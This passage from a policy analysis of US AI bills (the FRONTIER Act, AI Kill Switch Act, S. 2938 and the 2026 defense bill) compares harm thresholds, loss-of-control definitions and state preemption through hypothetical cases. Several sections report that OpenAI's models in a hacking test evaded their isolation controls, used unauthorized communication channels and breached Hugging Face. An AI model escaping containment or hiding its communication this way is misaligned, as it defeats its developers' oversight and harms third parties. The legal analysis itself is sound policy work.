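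Enactment in the defense bill is also weaker evidence of support for an AI provision than a recorded vote on that provision would be. The 2025 law ran to 1,259 pages, and a member who voted for it was mainly voting to fund and direct the military. Its passage shows that no one with the power to remove the AI provisions objected strongly enough to do so.

### The 2026 defense bill and chip exports

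The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the next defense bill on December 8, combining the committee's June version with the one the House passed in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also includes one division on managing forests and another on water projects, so the bill's form would not have kept out a frontier AI measure.

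The largest AI provisions concern exports. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, lists three bills included in the defense bill that would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines abroad. Members of both parties backed the three, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days.

These measures would impose mandatory limits on what American companies may sell, at a real cost to them. Congress has avoided imposing such limits on frontier developers. An earlier chip proposal, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling to China and other adversaries, did not make it into the defense bill in 2025. Chip legislation evidently took more than one attempt, even with support from both parties.

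### Why reporting and testing are easier to agree on

A bill that produces information lets members of Congress postpone their disagreement over how likely a catastrophe is. A senator who expects one and a senator who thinks the fears are exaggerated can both vote to test models, since each expects the results to help. Testing and reporting also give the government information it can use later while leaving most existing arrangements alone, including companies' control of their products and states' laws.

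Preemption, liability and the power to block a release each take something from someone immediately. Preemption takes authority from state legislatures, so it divides Republicans among themselves as well as from Democrats. Liability moves money from companies to injured people, and business groups and trial lawyers fought over that in Congress long before AI. The power to block releases goes to whichever administration is in office. In 2026, Democrats would have been giving it to a Commerce Department they did not trust, and Republicans had to expect a Democratic president to inherit it.

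The June draft combined an information law with preemption. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Democrats criticized the preemption, while Republicans said that regulation could undermine innovation.

Several bills fit this explanation badly. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is almost purely an information law, yet he was its only listed sponsor. The whistleblower bill would also help expose dangers without affecting state law, but it has not advanced. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act combined preemption with an emergency power and still attracted three members of each party. Even liability has drawn a sponsor from each party. In 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill that would let people sue AI companies under federal product liability law.

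Some of these exceptions matter less than others. Two senators' agreement on liability doesn't show that their parties agree, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors accepted provisions they might have opposed separately. Moran's bill and the whistleblower bill are more instructive. A bill that neither party objects to still needs a committee chair who wants to spend time on it, and companies have more reason to resist a reporting duty with fines of up to $2 million a day than an invitation to share flaws with NIST. The measures that have won committee votes make reporting and testing voluntary, and requiring either would be a considerable step further.

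Chip exports are the hardest case because Congress seems willing to impose binding rules on them. This is probably because the rules are aimed at China. Members who distrust domestic regulation can support export controls as national security policy, and the government has run such controls for decades. The same goes for the security standards in defense contracts and the nuclear launch ban, which restrict the government's own suppliers and officers. Support from both parties therefore seems to depend partly on whom a rule is meant to restrain. Congress has been more willing to regulate companies' dealings with China or the Pentagon than their decisions about which models to build and release.

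The evidence for this is thin. Nearly all the enacted examples passed in the same kind of bill, so it is hard to tell how much the provisions' own appeal helped them pass and how much being attached to a defense bill did. But not every AI proposal gets into a must-pass bill. Preemption failed to get into the 2025 defense bill, and in late 2024 Mike Johnson and Chuck Schumer could not complete a deal to attach a wider AI package to must-pass legislation.

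#### Letting companies slow down together

In July 2026, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to avoid the dispute over blocking releases. They submitted an amendment to the defense bill that would let AI companies agree among themselves to delay the release of a dangerous model. Competitors that make such an agreement today risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements to restrict competition.

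The text, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for July 13, covers help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to any of these. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Companies could share information about such risks, or coordinate a delay in training or release, if that was their only real purpose. Before coordinating a delay, they would have to describe to the attorney general the danger and what they planned to hold back. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith.

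The amendment would have removed one obstacle to the slowdown that Amodei and Altman called for two months later, without giving any official the power to order it. It would not have required any company to join, so a single competitor could still have raced ahead. Companies might also have used safety as an excuse to keep products scarce. The amendment expressly forbids price-fixing and dividing up markets when companies share information, but it does not repeat that rule for agreements to delay, where the temptation would be greater. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement made in bad faith.

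Schiff and Banks submitted the amendment, and the Senate ordered it to lie on the table, which made it available for consideration but did not approve it. It therefore has the support of only one member of each party, like the Kill Switch Act.

### What polls can show about votes

Public support for AI rules looks much stronger than support in Congress. According to Newsweek, the Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans favor safety guardrails and that more than half think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives. But Newsweek doesn't give the question wording, sample size or interview dates. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban on superintelligence, so the 91% may include people who would disagree about every bill in the table.

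An earlier Gallup survey asked about 3,100 adults in April and May 2025 whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules, including large majorities of Republicans and Democrats. This is better evidence because respondents had to choose between rules and faster development. Still, the question combined safety with data security, which many people may care about more, and the survey came before Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and the warnings of September 2026.

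Neither result can predict a vote on the FRONTIER Act. Respondents who want rules have not said whether the federal government or the states should write them, who should choose the auditors, or whether a cabinet secretary should be able to turn off a model. The bills have stalled on those points. National polls also don't measure how strongly people feel. A senator can safely disappoint 80% of voters on a subject few of them will remember at the next election, particularly if the president and a well-funded industry group care about it a great deal.

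## What the catastrophic-harm framing puts into bills and leaves out

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938), the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act all respond to fears of catastrophe but define the harm very differently. The same event could require a report within three days under one bill, permit a shutdown order under another and have no legal consequence under the third.

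The FRONTIER Act has the highest threshold, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, gives the number of people as "50+", but exactly 50 would not meet the threshold in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives.

The Kill Switch Act, a House bill, sets a threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in "economic damages" for one of its four kinds of incident. Economic damages is a broader term than property loss and could include a business's lost sales. But the threshold doesn't count injuries, so a model that maimed 500 people and killed nobody would meet it only through the economic damages it caused.

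S. 2938 sets no minimum level of harm for an "adverse AI incident", which can be anything from a threat to critical infrastructure to a failed attempt at deception.

| | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act (July) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of people | None | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | 10 killed |
| Minimum cost | None | More than $1 billion in property | $100 million in economic damages |
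| Must the harm come from one incident? | No | Yes | Unclear |
| "Loss of control" | Defined very broadly | Undefined | Defined broadly |
| Exemption for tests | None | Only for deception | For every kind of incident |
| Main use of the definition | Tells the Energy Department what to test for | Shapes safety plans, audits, reports and emergency orders | Triggers reports and permits orders |

The last row shows why the broadest definition has the weakest effect. Under S. 2938, a developer's duties depend on how much computing power it used, regardless of what happens afterward. LegisLetter calls the erosion of civil liberties a "reportable" risk under the bill, but the bill doesn't require anyone to report it.

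### Four cases

Suppose that the developer in each case is large enough for all three bills to cover it. The most likely results are:

| Case | S. 2938 | FRONTIER Act (July) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Adverse incident, but no report | Probably a report within 72 hours | Probably exempt as a test |
| Cyberattack with 12 deaths and $150 million in damage | Adverse incident, but no report | Report if the developer lost control; possible emergency order | Report within 15 days; possible order |
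| $2 billion in small frauds | Doubtful, and no report | No duty | Arguable |
| Biased hiring affecting a million people | Arguable, and no report | No duty | Arguable, but unlikely |

#### The Hugging Face breach

No known harm from the July breach came near any of the thresholds, so the result depends on what counts as losing control of a model. OpenAI acknowledges that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and used unauthorized channels to communicate. This would probably be a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act. The test setting would not help OpenAI much, because the bill exempts tests only in its item on deception, and courts often treat the omission of an exemption from other items as deliberate.

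The missing definition of "loss of control" matters more for the events of May. The unauthorized messages that OpenAI's staff noticed that month might have required a report if the term means that a model has gone beyond limits set by its developer. If it means that the developer can no longer stop the model, even the July attack might not qualify. If it did, a report would have been due on July 23, counting from July 20, when OpenAI connected its models to the attack. The company told the public on July 21.

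Two other items in the FRONTIER Act might apply. One covers models that deceive their developer in a way that reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk. It exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, so the exemption might not cover deception that arose during it. Officials would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI in that way. The other item covers unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure, and if they gained such access there, that alone would be reportable.

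Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted it to do more about such escapes. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that he was seeking new language on containing models and a committee vote in September. The proposed language was sensible because a duty to report an escape does not specify how secure a developer's test environment must be.

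The Kill Switch Act's exemption for structured tests probably excludes the breach. S. 2938 has no such exemption, and the breach easily fits its definition of loss of control. The bill would not have required OpenAI to report the breach, but the Energy Secretary could have demanded the internal model's code and weights for the testing program.

#### A cyberattack that kills 12 people

Suppose a model attacks the control systems of a regional power grid without human direction. Twelve people die, nobody else is seriously hurt, and the damage comes to $150 million.

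Either figure would be enough for the Kill Switch Act to apply. The company would have 15 days to report the attack, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order it to restrict or shut down the model. If a criminal had set the model loose, there could be a dispute over whether the bill applied, because it covers conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" and the criminal would have intended the attack. The natural reading is that the bill applies if either the developer or the operator did not intend the attack, but a company could argue that it applies only if neither of them intended it.

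To count as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act, the attack would have needed to cause 39 serious injuries on top of the 12 deaths. The developer would still have to report a loss of control, regardless of how much harm it caused. But the attack may not qualify as a loss of control if a criminal told the model to attack the grid and left it to work, because the model did what its user wanted.

Officials could also argue that the developer must report the 12 deaths because the bill requires a report of harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a model able to attack a power grid might have posed a risk of killing hundreds. The developer would answer that a risk of more than 50 casualties has not come true when 12 people die. The developer's reading fits the definition better, though the text is ambiguous.

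The emergency power, by contrast, concerns future harm. An attack that killed 12 people could be strong evidence that the same model might soon contribute to 60 deaths, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model even though its developer had no duty to report the attack.

S. 2938 would classify the attack as an adverse incident because it threatened critical infrastructure. The classification would matter for the Energy Department's tests but would not place any new duty on the developer.

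#### Two billion dollars in small frauds

The FRONTIER Act does not cover frauds that are small individually, even if their combined losses exceed its $1 billion threshold, because the threshold applies to a single incident. If criminals used AI models to cheat 400,000 people out of $5,000 each over a year, the losses would total $2 billion, but the frauds would fall outside the bill's definition. The bill lists theft by false pretense among the crimes a model might commit, but a scammer who read each message before sending it would also provide the human oversight that excludes a theft from the definition.

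The bill does not define what counts as a single incident. If one AI agent, working from one set of instructions, defrauded all 400,000 people in a weekend, a prosecutor could reasonably call it one incident, while frauds by a thousand gangs working separately all year would be at least a thousand incidents.

The Kill Switch Act does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and the $2 billion in fraud losses is 20 times its $100 million threshold. Read literally, the bill might cover the frauds, since the developers presumably did not intend them. But a developer could argue that the fraud was the scammers' conduct, not the model's. The losses might also be spread across many models. If criminals used 25 models equally, each would account for only $80 million. The reporting deadline starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, but the bill doesn't require anyone to add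 up the losses.

S. 2938's list does not include fraud. A model that helped scammers against its developer's rules would arguably meet the bill's broad definition of loss of control, but the developer would still have nothing to report.

#### Biased hiring

If employers used a model to rank job applicants and it unfairly placed members of one group lower, the FRONTIER Act would not apply, even if the model ranked millions of people. Unfair rankings do not kill people or destroy property, and discrimination is not one of the causes the act lists.

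More strangely, the Kill Switch Act might apply to the hiring case. The bias is probably unintended, and a lawyer could argue that the rejected applicants' lost wages meet the bill's $100 million threshold, which works out to $100 for each of the million applicants. But someone else got each job, and the bill does not specify whether that person's gain offsets the loss. The sponsors were almost certainly not thinking of hiring, and an order to shut down a general-purpose model would be a poor remedy.

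S. 2938 comes closest to naming hiring discrimination, because it lists a significant erosion of civil liberties and healthy labor markets. Its definition of loss of control might also apply. If an employer told a model to ignore race and the model relied on postal codes that closely tracked race, the model would arguably have deviated from the employer's rule. The bill would let the Energy Department study how likely this is, but it would give the applicants no remedy.

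People who face discrimination from hiring systems might get protection outside the catastrophic-harm bills. Federal civil rights law already lets people sue over discrimination in hiring. The 2023 Thune–Klobuchar bill would have required transparency reports on systems used for employment decisions, and an Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act has been in House committees since December 2025, according to LegisLetter.

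### Why drafters start with catastrophe

A bill about catastrophe can concentrate its duties on a few rich companies. Ripon Advance reported that Scott Franklin, the Florida Republican who cosponsors the FRONTIER Act, defended it as "focusing only on the handful of companies" behind the most advanced models. A law on fraud and hiring would also have to cover banks, employers and thousands of software firms, most of which have never trained a model.

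However, the number of companies covered is small mainly because of the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, not the harm definition. Congress could keep the same thresholds and require the same companies to report on large-scale fraud as well. The best argument against doing so is that every added harm requires its own experts and evidence and brings its own lawsuits. An office that must judge hiring tools as well as nerve agents may do both badly, especially if it has as little funding as the office in the July bill.

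National security is a better reason to separate the harms. Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may require classified information, while a state civil rights office can investigate biased hiring without a security clearance. The theft of model weights by a foreign government is a matter for intelligence agencies. Bullock argued that Illinois at its best has only a small fraction of the capacity for complex interstate regulation that the federal government has at its worst.

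Justifying a bill on security grounds also brings secrecy and exceptions. The FRONTIER Act lets developers redact public reports to protect national security, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A lawful military operation that used a frontier model and killed more than 50 people would not count. Supporters can reply that other laws govern military force, and that a public report describing how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker. Both points are reasonable, but the public would still have to rely on officials to judge what it should know.

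Sponsors also hope that a focus on catastrophic harm will appeal to both parties. Both oppose the use of nerve agents, but they have disagreed about discrimination law for decades. Three Republicans and three Democrats back the FRONTIER Act, which supports this view. But S. 2938 also has backing from both parties, even though it mentions civil liberties and labor markets. LegisLetter lists a second Republican, from Tennessee, alongside Hawley and Blumenthal. The catastrophe framing may therefore help win bipartisan support without being necessary for it.

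### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other harms?

Critics have long argued that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments in the United States and Britain with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results.

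Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about immediate problems such as bias, and others about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. They are weaker evidence about Congress, where time is limited. Even if senators worry about both bias and bioweapons, a committee that spends the last week before a recess on one bill cannot spend it on another. The experiments also measured reactions to headlines, while lawmakers have heard warnings from lobbyists, constituents and company executives for years.

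Research on how lawmakers talk about AI suggests that the neglect of some everyday harms is older than the current warnings. Daniel Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024) compared about five million public Twitter messages on AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. Schiff sorted the messages by whether they discussed the economics, geopolitics or ethics of AI, then examined whether changes in public discussion came before changes in lawmakers' discussion. Public attention to AI as a whole tended to change before lawmakers' attention did, but of the three subjects, the public seemed to influence lawmakers only on economics.

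This kind of study can show which change came first, but it cannot rule out that some other event caused both. The study also ends before ChatGPT's release, so it cannot measure the effect of the later warnings. Still, if public concern about ethics had little influence on Congress in 2020, the catastrophe framing cannot be the only reason that such concern has limited influence now.

Congress has also acted on one everyday harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. No frontier AI bill had passed by early December 2026, which is some evidence that warnings of catastrophe were not crowding out everything else. But the act's passage does not show that a bill on biased hiring would also have passed, because such images have an obvious victim and wrongdoer, and biased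 hiring often has neither.

### Helping or burdening the largest companies

The FRONTIER Act does not easily fit Andrew Ng's 2023 warning to the Senate that large companies might promote fear to get rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Its most expensive requirement, regular reviews by an independent verification organization, applies only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so a new competitor would not have to pay for them. If the reviews cost a covered company $20 million a year, that would be at most about 0.6% of its average yearly spending on AI development.

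Large companies could benefit in less direct ways. A licensed reviewer's approval might become a selling point that smaller developers could not afford, and banks or hospitals might start to require it. The July bill would also replace several state requirements with one national rule, which would most help companies that sell nationwide. But these advantages come from the approval and the limits on state law, so a fraud bill with the same provisions could create them just as easily.

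The opposite complaint is that the bill burdens the largest companies for harms that smaller ones could also cause. That is true, and thresholds based on money make the problem worse, since having less money does not make a developer's model safer. The usual defense is that the largest companies will probably reach dangerous abilities first. This seems plausible for now, but the argument weakens as others learn to build similar models for less.

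### Proving a danger before it happens

Catastrophes are hard to regulate partly because there are few examples to study. An evaluator who runs 3,000 independent trials without seeing a model do anything dangerous can be about 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous acts is below 1 in 1,000. If people use the model 10 million times a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 10,000 dangerous acts a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million trials without a dangerous act, all of which would have to resemble real use.

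Bills that define harm as catastrophe regulate the danger for which Congress has the least direct evidence. Bias in hiring is much easier to measure. If a model ranks 500,000 applicants from each of two groups and shortlists 10% of one and 8% of the other, the gap is 10,000 people. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 600. An investigator would still have to check whether the groups had similar qualifications, but the data exist.

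The reply is that waiting for direct evidence means waiting for the catastrophe, and that regulators can look for earlier signs, such as a model's ability to plan an attack or its attempts to escape a test. This is why three of the FRONTIER Act's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. Relying on these signs is probably the best answer available, but it makes the definition of "loss of control" even more important, because the definition would determine which signs reach the government.

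Officials would also need to find out what happened in an incident. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report the incident's date, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The new office could ask for more by regulation and could order extra assessments of the largest developers, but the bill gives it no power to subpoena documents or witnesses. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security subpoena power, and S. 2938 would let the Energy Secretary demand code, training data and weights.

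OpenAI and two independent research firms published their technical reports on the Hugging Face hack 36 days after OpenAI's first disclosure, and some information was still missing, according to *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). A government office without its own access, relying on OpenAI's account, could have waited just as long.

### What remains for the states

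Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the June draft's preemption and called state lawmakers a "backstop for tech accountability" in a story carried by ArcaMax. His objection was strong, because the draft would have displaced state laws on AI development whether or not they concerned catastrophe.

The catastrophe framing in the July bill preserves much of the states' power. The bill's limits on state disclosure and audit rules apply only to catastrophic risk, so a state could apparently still require an independent bias audit of a hiring model. It could also prosecute fraud. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who had criticized the June draft, praised the narrower preemption in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

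The cyberattack case is more troubling. If a criminal directed the attack on the power grid and it did not count as a loss of control, the developer might have no federal duty to report it, because the attack, with twelve deaths, would be too small to meet the federal definition. A state could not require a report either, since the July bill's limit on state incident-reporting laws covers any safety or security incident involving an AI model. Trahan's November revision would avoid this problem by letting states set stricter requirements.

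### Preparing the places that could be attacked

All three bills concentrate on AI companies and their models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on those abilities. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

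In the power-grid case, resilience might mean manual controls, backup generators at hospitals and staff who have practiced restoring power. Those precautions could reduce 12 deaths to none. They would also work if the model were foreign or anyone could download its weights, in which case an American regulator may have no company it can give orders to.

The June draft contained one measure of this kind. Bullock notes that it would have renewed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to exchange information about hacking threats. Obernolte and Trahan left it out when they turned the frontier section into a separate bill. The narrower bill was easier to explain, but it no longer included a direct way to help the likely targets of an attack.

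Resilience also has limits, because even if utilities can install backup equipment, no government can quickly protect a whole population from a new pathogen. Thousands of hospitals, utilities and local agencies would have to spend money on preparation, while a rule for frontier developers can start with a few companies. Congress could support preparation and regulate developers, and reports from developers would help defenders decide what to prepare for. But the FRONTIER Act would restrict incident reports to people with a specific need to know, and its yearly summaries to Congress, the first due by January 1, 2028, would leave out identifying details. If a developer told the Commerce Department within 72 hours that it had lost control of a model able to attack power grids, the bill would not require anyone to warn the utilities.
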